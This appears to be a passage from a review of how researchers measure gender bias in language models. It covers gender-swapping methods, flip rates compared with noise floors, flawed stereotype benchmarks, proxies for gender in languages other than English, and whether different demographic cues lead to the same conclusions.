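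Nouns cause other errors. The dictionary includes non-equivalent pairs such as bachelor/spinster, and it matches "governor" with "matron", so "the governor of Texas" would become "the matron of Texas". It also pairs "manager" with "manageress". In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) consider this pairing counterproductive. "Manager" is now a neutral word, and swapping it treats every manager in the original text as a man.

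Swapping can also make statements about real people false, for example by changing "Queen Elizabeth" to "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore leave a gendered word unchanged if it refers to someone with a proper name. With this exception, swapping reduced bias in their language model by only 46%.

The exception leaves a lot of text unchanged. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of a text about Tom that continues "He is a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, the copy is the same as the original, and "he" now appears with "executive" twice. They argue that this could strengthen the bias. The rest of the corpus doubles too, so the association may just persist rather than grow stronger, but the method still hasn't removed it.

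### Pairing names

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swapped first names. They took the 2,500 most common names for each gender from US Social Security records and used a matching algorithm to give each name a partner that is about as common and about as strongly gendered.

Both criteria are necessary. If the algorithm matched names only by how common they are, it might pair John with Taylor, a name that both women and men have. A text about a man called Taylor would then become one about John, with "she" as the pronoun. If it matched names only by how strongly gendered they are, it might pair James, a very common name, with Sybil, a rare one. Most mentions of Sybil in the new corpus would then come from texts about men called James, so Sybil would acquire masculine associations. Some names, such as Rose and Mark, are also ordinary words, so the program needs software that recognises names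 in context.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also stopped duplicating the text. In a duplicated corpus, nearly every word occurs an even number of times and no word occurs just once, unlike in natural text. Their method, counterfactual data substitution, either swaps the gendered words in a document or leaves it unchanged, with equal probability, and keeps only that version. Making this choice once per document keeps each person's gender consistent from one sentence to the next.

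They trained word embeddings on the new text and repeated Gonen and Goldberg's test, in which a program sorts previously biased words into two groups. With both changes, the match between the groups and gender fell by 58% for news articles and 39% for Wikipedia. Only the other versions that swapped names came close. A classifier could still recover the original gender association of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words.

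Swapping gendered words did less damage than removing a gender direction. On harmless analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", the untreated news embedding had an error rate of 9.3%. Swapping lowered that rate, while removing the gender direction raised it to at least 27.1%.

### The dispute over "he gave birth"

Swapping every gendered word turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth". Devinney and colleagues quote papers that call such sentences "meaningless", "nonsensical" or biologically inaccurate. They reply that the sentence is uncommon but makes perfect sense, and is sometimes true because some trans men give birth.

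They make a similar point about Queen Elizabeth. Calling Elizabeth II a king would misgender her, but another person named Elizabeth could be a king, as a character in the *Pirates of the Caribbean* films is. They think researchers should distinguish between words that refer to a specific person, an unknown person and a group.

Devinney and colleagues are right about the meaning of the sentence, but swapping such texts can still cause problems in training and testing. If a program swapped the gendered words in half of a corpus's descriptions of births, a model would learn from text in which "he" gives birth as often as "she". In a test, a model might respond differently to the swapped version because the situation is rare, even if the model generally treats women and men alike. Researchers can therefore reasonably leave such texts out, but their results then do not cover pregnant trans men,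 for whom errors by a medical system could be serious.

### Flip rate and noise floor

When researchers use swapped texts as a test, they often report the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes:

flip rate = pairs with different answers / all pairs.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an answer can change even when the prompt stays the same. The noise floor is the share of answers that differ between two runs of the same prompt. If 12% of a model's decisions change after a swap and 10% change on a re-run, most of the changes after the swap probably have nothing to do with gender.

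Young and Matthews (2026) say in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that few audits make this comparison. In their earlier audit of emergency triage, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. They also cite a study by Rohith Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their clinical decisions when the same prompt was repeated. The tasks differed, so the figures can't simply be subtracted, but a flip rate of 10% means little without knowing how often the model changes its answer to an identical prompt.

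A flip rate close to the noise floor doesn't prove equal treatment either. Suppose a model recommends home care in 60% of runs when the patient is a man and 40% when the patient is a woman. Two runs for the man will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and a run for the man will differ from a run for the woman 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A gap of 20 percentage points therefore raises the flip rate only four points above the floor. The flip rate also doesn't show which gender benefits, so researchers need to report the average difference between the versions too.

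### Care notes with the gender swapped

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) swapped the gendered words in real descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers at a London local authority. Rickman then tested whether language models would summarise the same description differently for a woman and a man.

Rickman used Meta's Llama 3, rather than a dictionary, to write the swapped versions. The model first corrected typing errors in each note, so that the two versions would not differ in spelling, and then changed the gender. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number or length, and also excluded notes that could not sensibly be swapped, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy. That left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

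Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, themes or individual words, while Google's Gemma showed the most. The table shows how many times selected terms appeared in Gemma's 3,702 summaries for each gender.

| Term | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
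| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma's summaries used the word "text" more often for women because they tended to begin with phrases like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", whereas summaries for men described the man directly. One man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". When the same note was about a woman, with only the gendered words swapped, the summary called these "subsequent health complications".

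Two older models, BART and T5, also showed some differences. BART, for example, used "emotional" 33 times for women and six times for men.

Some of Gemma's differences are small. Physical health terms were only about 5% more common for men, and "disabled" was rare for both genders. Rickman's tests of whole themes probably overstate how certain the results are, because they count each word as a separate observation even though six summaries came from each version of a note. The evidence for individual words is stronger because Rickman also required a difference in a second analysis that compared summaries of the same note.

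Sentiment scores alone would have misleadingly suggested bias against men, because Gemma's summaries were more negative about them. Care services depend on need, so a woman could receive less support if a summary plays down her illnesses. Rickman suggests that this may happen but did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's decision. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about newer ones.

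Rickman also tested three sentiment programs on the male and female versions of the notes, before any model had summarised them. One program scored the two versions differently. Rickman dropped it because it would have indicated bias even between summaries that differed only in their gendered words.

### Pain cases compared with re-runs

Young and Matthews started with cases that contained no gendered words and added the patient's identity. One version might begin "a 38-year-old Black woman", and another might give only a name. They combined four races with two sexes to make eight identities, and compared the White man with each of the other seven in the same case. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid.

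In a pilot, when a case included the patient's own pain rating, the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of responses. They were hardly judging the patient's pain, so the test could not have revealed bias in their judgement. Young and Matthews removed the ratings and described the patient's behaviour instead.

Their first study had four open models assess six cases. Most comparisons used the same seed, a number that controls a model's random choices, for both patients. The table gives the percentage of strong-opioid decisions that changed when the prompt stated race and sex.

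| Model | Same prompt, different seed (noise floor) | Different identity, different seed | Different identity, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% | 2.9% |

The last column is low partly because using the same seed removes much of the randomness, so the fair comparison with the noise floor is the middle column, which exceeds the floor by at most 1.7 percentage points.

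The second study, in November 2026, tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with reasoning switched on or off. It added 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier dataset. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 were significant at the 5% level, but none were after correction for the number of comparisons. Six remained significant under a less strict correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients.

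This is good evidence that any differences in pain ratings were small. On the clinician's cases, Young and Matthews could rule out a difference of more than about a quarter of a point. The evidence on opioids is weaker, and Young and Matthews describe those results as "no detected difference, not proof of none". With only six cases, the first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. On the 50 clinician-written cases, most differences were within ten points, but the data could not rule out gaps of up to about 16 points for every comparison. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for other patients to be offered one more often.

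The study is also less informative about sex than about race. Young and Matthews had no hypothesis about sex, call their comparisons of women and men exploratory, and did not preregister either study. Each set has seven comparisons, and only the one between White women and White men isolates sex, for a total of 198 of the 1,386 comparisons. They also compared women and men within each race and averaged the results, but the differences in pain ratings had no consistent direction.

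These results do not contradict Rickman's. Rickman found gender differences in the content and wording of Gemma's summaries. Young and Matthews instead asked for a number, a choice of treatment and a short explanation, and they did not analyse the explanation. They acknowledge that this restricted format could hide a bias that would appear in free text.

### Sentence pairs that differ in too much

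Some widely used bias tests use sentence pairs written by crowd workers. In CrowS-Pairs, one sentence is about a disadvantaged group and the other is meant to be nearly identical but about an advantaged group. StereoSet usually keeps the group and changes the description. Both tests cover race and religion as well as gender. They measure how often a language model gives the more stereotyped option a higher probability, and the ideal score is 50%.

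*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined samples from these datasets and from the pronoun tests WinoBias and Winogender for faults ranging from spelling mistakes to pairs that did not involve a stereotype. The title refers to a StereoSet item, supposedly about race, that begins with someone who likes Norwegian salmon.

| Dataset | Pairs without any of the faults |
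|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% |
| StereoSet, sentence with a continuation | 0% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% |
| WinoBias, answer depends on world knowledge | 22% |
| WinoBias, answer depends on grammar | 38% |
| Winogender | 58% |

Many sentence pairs differ in more than the group they mention. One CrowS-Pairs item contrasts "He is Asian and nerdy" with "She is white and outgoing", which changes gender, race and personality together. If a model gives the first sentence a higher probability, nobody can tell which change was responsible. A StereoSet item about a mover pairs "He was huge and gruff" with a much longer sentence about a woman carefully moving someone's belongings. A language model generally gives longer sentences lower probabilities, so it could score the first one higher regardless of what it associates with movers.

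The percentages are estimates from about 100 pairs per dataset, and even a single typo counted against a pair. But ignoring basic grammar and consistency errors raises the share for CrowS-Pairs only from 3% to 7%, so careful editing would not have fixed most of its pairs. Winogender did much better, despite the faults described earlier.

StereoSet is still in use. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) included it among 13 tests of compressed models. Stronger compression moved scores on StereoSet and a similar test towards the supposed ideal of 50%, but also made the models less accurate in general and increased stereotyping on WinoBias. A model can score near 50% because it is worse at telling sentences apart.

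### Topics that differ between women and men

A well-made swap is a good test for unequal treatment because it can detect whether a system depends on explicit cues such as "Mrs", "she" or "daughter". But dictionary swaps usually cover only women and men, because each word has one partner. Adding singular "they" would also mean changing verbs and finding neutral partners for words such as "queen".

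Swaps are much less informative about differences in people's lives. Rickman had good reason to exclude notes about domestic violence and mastectomies, but the study therefore can't show how well the models summarise such notes. A model that summarised them badly would probably harm more women than men. Longer records are more likely to contain such details, which is one reason Rickman used short ones.

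Swapping gendered words leaves other details unchanged. If "she" becomes "he" in a note about a retired midwife who was widowed young, the note still describes the same career and family. A model may associate those details with women, so the new version is not necessarily a typical note about a man. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) raises the related concern that a model trained on data with people's names hidden may still rely on names in use, because real texts contain them.

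A swap also misses any bias that affects both versions equally. Suppose a model always omits from its summaries the fact that a person is caring for a disabled spouse. The summaries of the two versions will match, and the flip rate will be zero. But if most of the carers in the records are women, the omission will mostly affect women.

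## Languages in which the English proxies do not work

Researchers designed most of the tests described so far for English. Devinney and colleagues found that 82.5% of the papers in their first round dealt only with English. In the second round, 42% dealt with other languages, more than twice the earlier share. The rise is too large to be due to chance, but some of it could come from a change in method, since they took the first set from existing bibliographies and found the second by keyword search.

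Newer figures cover only research beyond English, so they can't show whether the English-only share has fallen. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers published by the end of 2024, most of them about gender. Counting each language of a multilingual test separately, they found 376 tests in 67 languages. Chinese had the most (30), followed by Spanish (28) and then French and German (24 each). Five of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, including Hausa and Javanese, had none.

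Peer review may add to the imbalance. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) used a classifier to find NLP paper reviews that were biased because of the language studied. The classifier flagged 14.79% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.37% for papers on English. In most of the flagged reviews, the bias was against the paper.

### One sentence in three languages

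Persian, Turkish and Finnish have no gendered third-person pronouns. Finnish "hän" means both "he" and "she". Spanish and German mark gender on nouns and on the words that agree with them. The table shows what each proxy picks up in "The nurse called her mother" and its translations.

| Proxy | English: The nurse called her mother | Finnish: Sairaanhoitaja soitti äidilleen | Spanish: La enfermera llamó a su madre |
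|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "her" | nothing | nothing, because "su" can mean "his", "her" or "their" |
| List of gendered nouns | "mother" | "äiti" (mother), if the software recognises the inflected form | "madre" |
| Grammatical gender | nothing | nothing | "la enfermera" and "madre" are feminine |
| Swapping the nurse's gender | "her" becomes "his" | nothing to swap | "la enfermera" becomes "el enfermero" |

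The only feminine noun in the Finnish sentence refers to the nurse's mother. A swap dictionary would change "mother" to "father" and leave the nurse's gender unspecified. In Spanish the nurse is clearly a woman, but a pronoun count would miss her. It would also miss many other people, because Spanish speakers usually leave out subject pronouns, as in "Está cansada" ("She is tired"). Replacing "the nurse" with a first name would suggest a gender in all three languages.

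Tests that compare two nearly identical sentences are hard to adapt to languages without gendered pronouns and to languages with grammatical gender. Gamboa and colleagues give the example of "He was timid" and "She was timid", which both become "Hän oli arka" in Finnish, leaving nothing to compare. In French, translation can make the two sentences less alike. "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot" could become "Les femmes sont bavardes" and "Les hommes sont bavards", in which half the words differ. The French translation of CrowS-Pairs avoids this with "parlent à tort et à travers", a phrase for talking too much that is the same for women and men.

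Swedish has "hon" (she), "han" (he) and the gender-neutral "hen", which the Swedish Academy added to its word list in 2015. Unlike English "they", "hen" is only singular, so a count of it does not include references to groups or multiple objects. But writers use "hen" both for non-binary people and for people whose gender is unknown, and a count does not distinguish these uses.

### Grammatical gender as a proxy

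In a language like Spanish, a researcher can often read a person's gender from the form of a noun or adjective, as with "enfermera" (a female nurse) and "enfermero" (a male nurse). But "la víctima" ("the victim") is feminine even when the victim is a man, and the German word "Mädchen" ("girl") is neuter. Masculine forms are also often generic. Gamboa and colleagues note that the usual Icelandic word for any nurse is the masculine "hjúkrunarfræðingur", although a feminine word exists.

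Word embeddings mix grammatical and social gender because they learn from neighbouring words. The Spanish word "mesa" ("table") appears with "la" and feminine adjectives, and so does "enfermera" ("female nurse"). *Is She Even Relevant?* describes a 2019 study in which Hila Gonen and colleagues compared pairs of nouns for objects in German and Italian and found that nouns with the same grammatical gender were closer together than their English translations. A gender direction computed from Spanish words for women and men may therefore give "mesa" a feminine score unrelated to stereotypes.

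One remedy is to estimate a separate direction for grammatical gender. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* does this with about 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French, half masculine and half feminine. In the simplest version, the direction is the difference between the average masculine and average feminine representations. The study then removes this direction from words' representations with the same kind of subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues used on words such as "nurse".

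Objects can have social associations too. Spanish writers often link the moon ("luna", feminine) with softness and the sun ("sol", masculine) with strength. The study therefore placed every noun in the same bland sentences, such as one describing it as mentioned in a text. These sentences gave a cleaner grammatical direction than sentences from Wikipedia. The subtraction could also remove too much, since the grammatical gender of "actriz" ("actress") does reflect the person's gender. To check for this, the study measured whether 100 pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" remained distinct.

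The amount of gender marking can also affect comparisons between languages. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) found a clearer pattern of gender bias in Russian than in Thai or Indonesian, and suggests that Russian grammar reinforces bias in models. Another possible explanation is that the test detects more bias in Russian simply because more Russian words mark gender.

### Persian names in place of pronouns

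Persian has no gendered pronouns, so *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* asks models for names instead. Each of its 96 prompts describes a person and asks for a suitable Persian name. The description gives an academic field in 66 prompts, and a profession, a colour or a sport in ten prompts each. An English version asks for English names. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered each prompt 100 times in each language, and the researchers labelled the names by gender with the tools described earlier.

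In both languages, the models gave almost no women's names to engineers, plumbers and carpenters, and mostly women's names to nurses. In Persian, Gemini produced no women's names for engineering and technology or for business and economics.

The comparison between the languages is less clear than the abstract suggests. It reports greater disparities in Persian, but the study's own index of skew is higher in English for every model except Gemini. For *N* categories, with *p* as the share of women's names in each, the index is

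(1/*N*) Σ |2*p* − 1|.

The index is 0 at parity and 1 when every category has names of only one gender, whichever gender that is. Suppose a model gives women's names to 30% of people in every field in Persian and 90% in English. The index is then 0.4 in Persian and 0.8 in English, although women are underrepresented only in Persian. The models produced more women's names in English, so "greater disparities" seems to mean a stronger skew towards men.

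The two versions also use different names. English names taken from colours, such as Violet, tend to be women's names. According to the study, this may explain why characters who like a given colour were more often female in English. The name tools were also less reliable in Persian. In a manual check of 200 names, Genderize was right for 95% of the Persian names and 98% of the English ones. The results are good evidence of stereotypes within each language but weaker evidence about which language has more of them.

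### Dutch job titles

Dutch has gendered pronouns, but "zij" can mean "she" or "they", and "haar" can mean "her" or "hair". Many job titles have both a feminine form with a suffix and an unmarked form that was historically masculine but is now used for everyone. A male nurse is a "verpleger", and a female nurse can be a "verpleger" or a "verpleegster".

*Is She Even Relevant?* tested whether a sentence's subject could override the masculine associations of the unmarked form. The researchers trained a BERT model on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words, and computed a gender direction from pairs such as "man" and "vrouw" ("woman"), leaving out "zij" and "haar". They then gave the model 5,148 sentences like "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). They counted a result as correct if the representation of the job title fell on the side of the subject's gender. They classed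 a job as typical of whichever gender held most of those jobs, according to Dutch statistics.

| Subject and job title | Job typical of the subject's gender | Job typical of the other gender |
|---|---|---|
| Man, unmarked title | 93% | 40% |
| Woman, unmarked title | 60% | 9% |
| Woman, feminine title | 97% | 83% |

Across all the sentences, accuracy was 82.5% for jobs typical of the person's gender and 43.7% for the others. With an unmarked title such as "loodgieter" (plumber), the word "vrouw" (woman) rarely moved the title to the feminine side. A masculine default cannot be the only cause, because accuracy was also only 40% for men in jobs typical of women. Accuracy was high for feminine titles mainly because the suffix marks the gender, so the model needs little from the rest of the sentence.

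This test examines one direction in the representation of one word. The model could have stored the plumber's gender elsewhere, for example in the representation of "vrouw", and used it to choose a later pronoun. The model is also small, and the researchers built it so they could follow its training. The 9% is therefore weak evidence of how a current chatbot would handle a Dutch sentence about a female plumber.

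### Translation forces a choice

Translators from English into Spanish must often give a job title a gender that the English title lacks. WinoMT, which Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues published in 2019, tests whether machine translation systems choose the right one. It combines the English sentences of Winogender and WinoBias, in which a pronoun shows the gender of one of two people. In "The carpenter called the customer because she had finished the table", for example, "she" refers to the carpenter, so a system should write "la carpintera" and misgenders her if it writes "el carpintero".

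WinoMT can therefore measure unequal performance, with grammatical gender in the translation as the proxy, but it has no reference translations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) uses reference translations that professional translators were hired to produce for 100 of the sentences.

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, adapted WinoMT to Basque, which has neither grammatical gender nor gendered pronouns. English sentences that differed only in "he" and "she" became identical in Basque, so they removed the duplicates, leaving 1,827 sentences. Fifteen systems translated these into Spanish, and 14 of them also translated them into French. Since the Basque sentences don't reveal the workers' gender, a masculine or feminine translation can't be counted as an error, and the test instead measures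 which gender a system assumes.

All the systems favoured masculine forms. For translation into Spanish, the correlation between an occupation's share of feminine forms and its share of women in Basque Country employment statistics was 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women, were the most extreme case. On average, the systems used the masculine form for them in Spanish about 24 times as often as expected from the statistics.

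That ratio exaggerates differences between occupations. If a system made every worker masculine, it would exceed the expected rate by a factor of about 29 for housekeepers but only 2 for an occupation that is half men. The masculine is also the conventional Spanish form for a person of unknown gender, so human translators might often choose it too. Murillo and colleagues had no human translations into Spanish or French for comparison. The correlations are more informative about stereotypes, because an equally strong preference for the masculine for every job would not produce them.

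In the opposite direction, the researchers translated masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences into Basque. Most differences in quality between the two versions were small and not significant. Many systems translated the masculine versions slightly better from Spanish, but there was no consistent pattern from English.

### Models and human baselines in four languages

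A bias score that varies between languages could reflect real differences between societies. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, therefore compared models with people. They told six models that a company had decided to hire "Candidate A", gave only the candidate's sex and asked for ratings on a 100-item personality questionnaire. Each model completed the questionnaire 400 times for each sex in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese.

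The main result concerns emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. For average scores *M* and standard deviations *SD*, the difference between women and men is

*d* = (*M*_women − *M*_men) / [(*SD*_women + *SD*_men) / 2].

The human figures come from an earlier study in which women and men rated themselves. That study did not cover mainland China, so its Hong Kong figures are used instead.

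| Source of ratings | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rating themselves | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro (Japan) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korea) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

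Claude's difference in Korean is five times the Korean baseline, but the baseline records how people describe themselves, not what they assume about a stranger. As Choi and colleagues acknowledge, the ratio therefore does not mean that Claude stereotypes five times as much as Koreans do.

The standard deviations also measure different things. For people, they measure how much individuals vary, and for a model, how much its answers about the same imaginary candidate vary between runs. A gap of 0.4 points gives *d* = 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.8 but *d* = 2 if it is 0.2, so a model that answers consistently can get a high score from a modest gap. Comparing one model's scores across languages is safer, though its consistency may also vary by language.

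The gender cue also differed between languages. The English questionnaire needs "he" or "she" anyway, but the Korean and Japanese versions normally use "this person", which the researchers replaced with gendered pronouns. Repeated over 100 items, these pronouns may draw more attention to gender than English ones do. That could help explain Claude's higher score in Korean, but not why GPT-5.2 scored lower in Korean than in English.

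Totals can be similar across languages even when the stereotypes differ. Claude's ranking of the 16 emotionality items by gender difference was much the same in English and Japanese (a correlation of 0.83) but not in English and Korean (0.26).

### Keeping a measure comparable

Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) designed *EuroGEST* to work in 30 European languages. They started with English sentences, such as "I am emotional", that express 16 stereotypes. In Slovak the adjective shows the speaker's gender, so the test compares the probabilities a model assigns to "Som emotívny" (masculine) and "Som emotívna" (feminine). When a sentence doesn't show the speaker's gender, the test adds "the man said" or "the woman said". It doesn't use "he said" and "she said" because seven of the languages lack gendered pronouns or don't use them in this construction.

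*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* criticises EuroGEST for equating grammatical gender with social gender. The objection is weak for these sentences, because "emotívna" agrees in gender with the speaker. It would be serious for a count that included nouns for inanimate things, such as "table" or "moon".

A bigger problem is that models prefer masculine forms more strongly in some languages than in others, partly because those forms are more common in training data. Rowe and colleagues therefore rank the stereotypes within each language, or divide the average masculine preference for stereotypes about men by the average for stereotypes about women, instead of comparing raw preferences across languages. If these averages are 0.60 and 0.50 in one language and 0.84 and 0.70 in another, the ratio is 1.2 in both, even though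 the overall masculine preference is much stronger in the second. Subtracting would give 0.10 and 0.14, so the comparison depends on the formula. Ranking avoids that choice but does not show how strong a stereotype is.

The 24 tested models most strongly associated women with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being leaders, strong, tough and professional. This pattern held across the languages, which makes it more convincing than a comparison of scores between, say, Slovak and Finnish, whose items signal gender differently. Many of the Slovak items use an adjective ending, while the Finnish ones use the word for "man" or "woman". The sentences also differ between languages, because the researchers discarded poor translations and pairs that differed in more than one word, which left between 1,120 and 3,360 sentences per language.

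Paraphrasing, as in the French example, usually preserves what a test measures. Replacing "he" and "she" with "the man" and "the woman" changes the test only a little, since the cue still states gender outright, but first names change it more because they also suggest age and class. A researcher who has to use names in Finnish can make a fair comparison with English by rebuilding the English test with names too, instead of using published scores for "he" and "she".

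## Whether different proxies give the same answer

Suppose two research teams test the same chatbot for unequal treatment. One signals gender with first names, and the other tells the chatbot that the user is a woman or a man. If both find the same gap, the agreement supports both proxies, because they have different weaknesses that are unlikely to produce the same gap. First names also suggest age and class. A stated gender does not, but it can make a prompt look like a gender test, which changes how models answer. Agreement between different proxies is evidence of convergent validity, which a study with only one proxy can't provide, however many prompts it uses.

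If the teams get different results, one cue may be too weak for the chatbot to detect the user's gender. A cue may also convey something besides gender, like the word lists in Sedoc and Ungar's study that turned out to measure age.

The cues may also trigger different biases. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Neumann and colleagues that found more representational bias when the prompt stated who the user was, and more allocational bias when it listed stereotypical traits, such as a liking for action films. In a case like this, neither proxy is wrong, and a researcher who dropped one would miss a real bias.

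### Advice for women and men

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared cues for race and gender using 14.8 million prompts. In each prompt, a user asks whether some symptoms need a doctor, what starting salary to ask for, or whether something that happened to them was illegal. The model must reply with "yes", "no" or a number, and the right answer does not depend on the user's gender.

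The prompts signalled gender in three ways. Some included a note, as if from the chatbot's memory, that gave the user's first name. The names came from three published lists, with 50 names from each list for every combination of race and gender. Other prompts included a note stating the user's gender, sometimes with race or nationality. The rest began with a real woman's or man's earlier conversation with a chatbot, taken from one of two datasets.

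For each cue, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average result for women by the average result for men. A ratio of 1 means the two averages are equal, and a ratio above 1 means more "yes" answers or higher salaries for women. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios across the cues.

| Task | Model | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Cues that disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
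| Medical | GPT-5.2 | 0.985 | 1.001 | 1 of 7 |
| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.977 | 1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Medical | OLMo 2 7B | 0.994 | 1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Legal | GPT-5.2 | 0.989 | 1.019 | 1 of 6 |
| Legal | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.990 | 1.032 | 2 of 7 |
| Legal | OLMo 2 7B | 1.003 | 1.046 | 0 of 7 |
| Salary | GPT-5.2 | 0.999 | 1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Salary | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 1.007 | 2 of 7 |
| Salary | OLMo 2 7B | 0.976 | 1.004 | 2 of 7 |

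In every row except OLMo's legal advice, at least two cues produced gender gaps in opposite directions. Tonneau and colleagues counted a reversal when two ratios were on opposite sides of 1 and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, but one of the two ratios can still be indistinguishable from 1. In GPT-5.2's medical advice, for example, no cue produced an advantage for women of more than 0.1%, so the cues differ in whether they show a slight disadvantage for women or none. The reversal is more substantial in OLMo's salary advice. If a man were told to ask for $90,000, a woman would be told to ask for about $2,160 less with one cue and $360 more with another.

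Tonneau and colleagues also classified each cue's result as favouring women, favouring men or showing parity, and compared it with the majority result for the same task and model. A study that used a single cue would have differed from the majority in 14 of 62 cases (22.6%), but never when that cue was a list of names. This doesn't make names the most accurate proxy, because three of the six or seven cues for each task and model were lists of names. When those lists agreed with each other, few other cues had to match them to form a majority.

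The results for race were less consistent. Reversals again appeared in eight of the nine combinations of task and model, but individual cues gave a different result from the majority in 32.4% of cases. One of the race cues, African American dialect, often gave different results from the others and has no counterpart in the gender test.

### How similar are the effects of two cues?

A ratio summarises thousands of answers, and two cues could produce the same ratio by changing different ones. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the cues prompt by prompt. If *y*(*p*, *c*) is the average answer to prompt *p* with cue *c*, and *y*(*p*, 0) is the answer without any cue, the effect of the cue is

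*e*(*p*, *c*) = *y*(*p*, *c*) − *y*(*p*, 0).

Tonneau and colleagues then calculated how strongly the effects of each pair of cues correlated across all the prompts. On average, for race, the effects of the three name lists were almost perfectly correlated (*r* ≈ 0.99), although the lists share few names, and those of the two sets of conversations were also highly correlated (0.92). The correlation was lower between names and stated race (0.84), and only about 0.7 between conversations and other cues. The paper reports similar patterns for gender but shows them only in a chart.

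So the choice of name list mattered little, whereas the six published word lists for women that Antoniak and Mimno compared gave widely varying results. But the 0.99 is probably too high. Both effects in each comparison are differences from the same no-cue answer, which is partly random. If the model happens to answer "no" to a prompt it would usually answer with "yes", every cue will seem to have made "yes" more likely. GPT-5.2 answered each no-cue prompt only once, while the figures for names are averages over many names. Two lists could therefore agree to some extent even if names had no effect.

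Tonneau and colleagues found evidence that some proxies signal group membership weakly and that some add other differences to the prompt. When they asked the models to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified over 99% of Black users from an explicit statement, but 5% to 36% from a name and under 2% from a conversation. They did not repeat this check for gender, which most first names signal more clearly than race. Adding conversations also lengthened the prompts from an average of 42 words to 182 in one dataset and 288 in the other. They could match women's and men's conversations by opening question in only one dataset, so in the other, a difference between women and men could come from what they had talked about.

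The gender comparison covers only women and men. It also uses only names and conversations of Black and White Americans. The gaps may therefore partly reflect combinations of race and gender, and may not hold for women and men in general.

### Cues for non-binary users

Weeber and colleagues ran a similar comparison that included non-binary people. They put 1,666 questions to seven models from 2024 or 2025 and signalled the user's gender, race or age in six ways. Four used a name or an explicit statement of the attribute, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a chatbot in advance). The other two used earlier conversations, either real or written by a language model.

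The six cues gave very similar results overall, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96, but they led to different conclusions about bias. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and attribute for significant differences between groups. They found such differences in 20 combinations when the user's message stated the attribute, in nine with real conversations, and in only one with a name in the system prompt. Only two of those nine showed exactly the same differences with another cue.

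A high correlation between the raw answers from two proxies is poor evidence that they show the same gender gap, because the correlation mainly reflects differences between questions. Suppose a model advises men to see a doctor in 10%, 50% and 90% of runs for three symptoms. If one proxy gives the same rates for women and another gives 15%, 55% and 95%, the two sets of rates for women have a correlation of 1. Yet the first proxy shows no gender gap and the second shows a gap of five percentage points.

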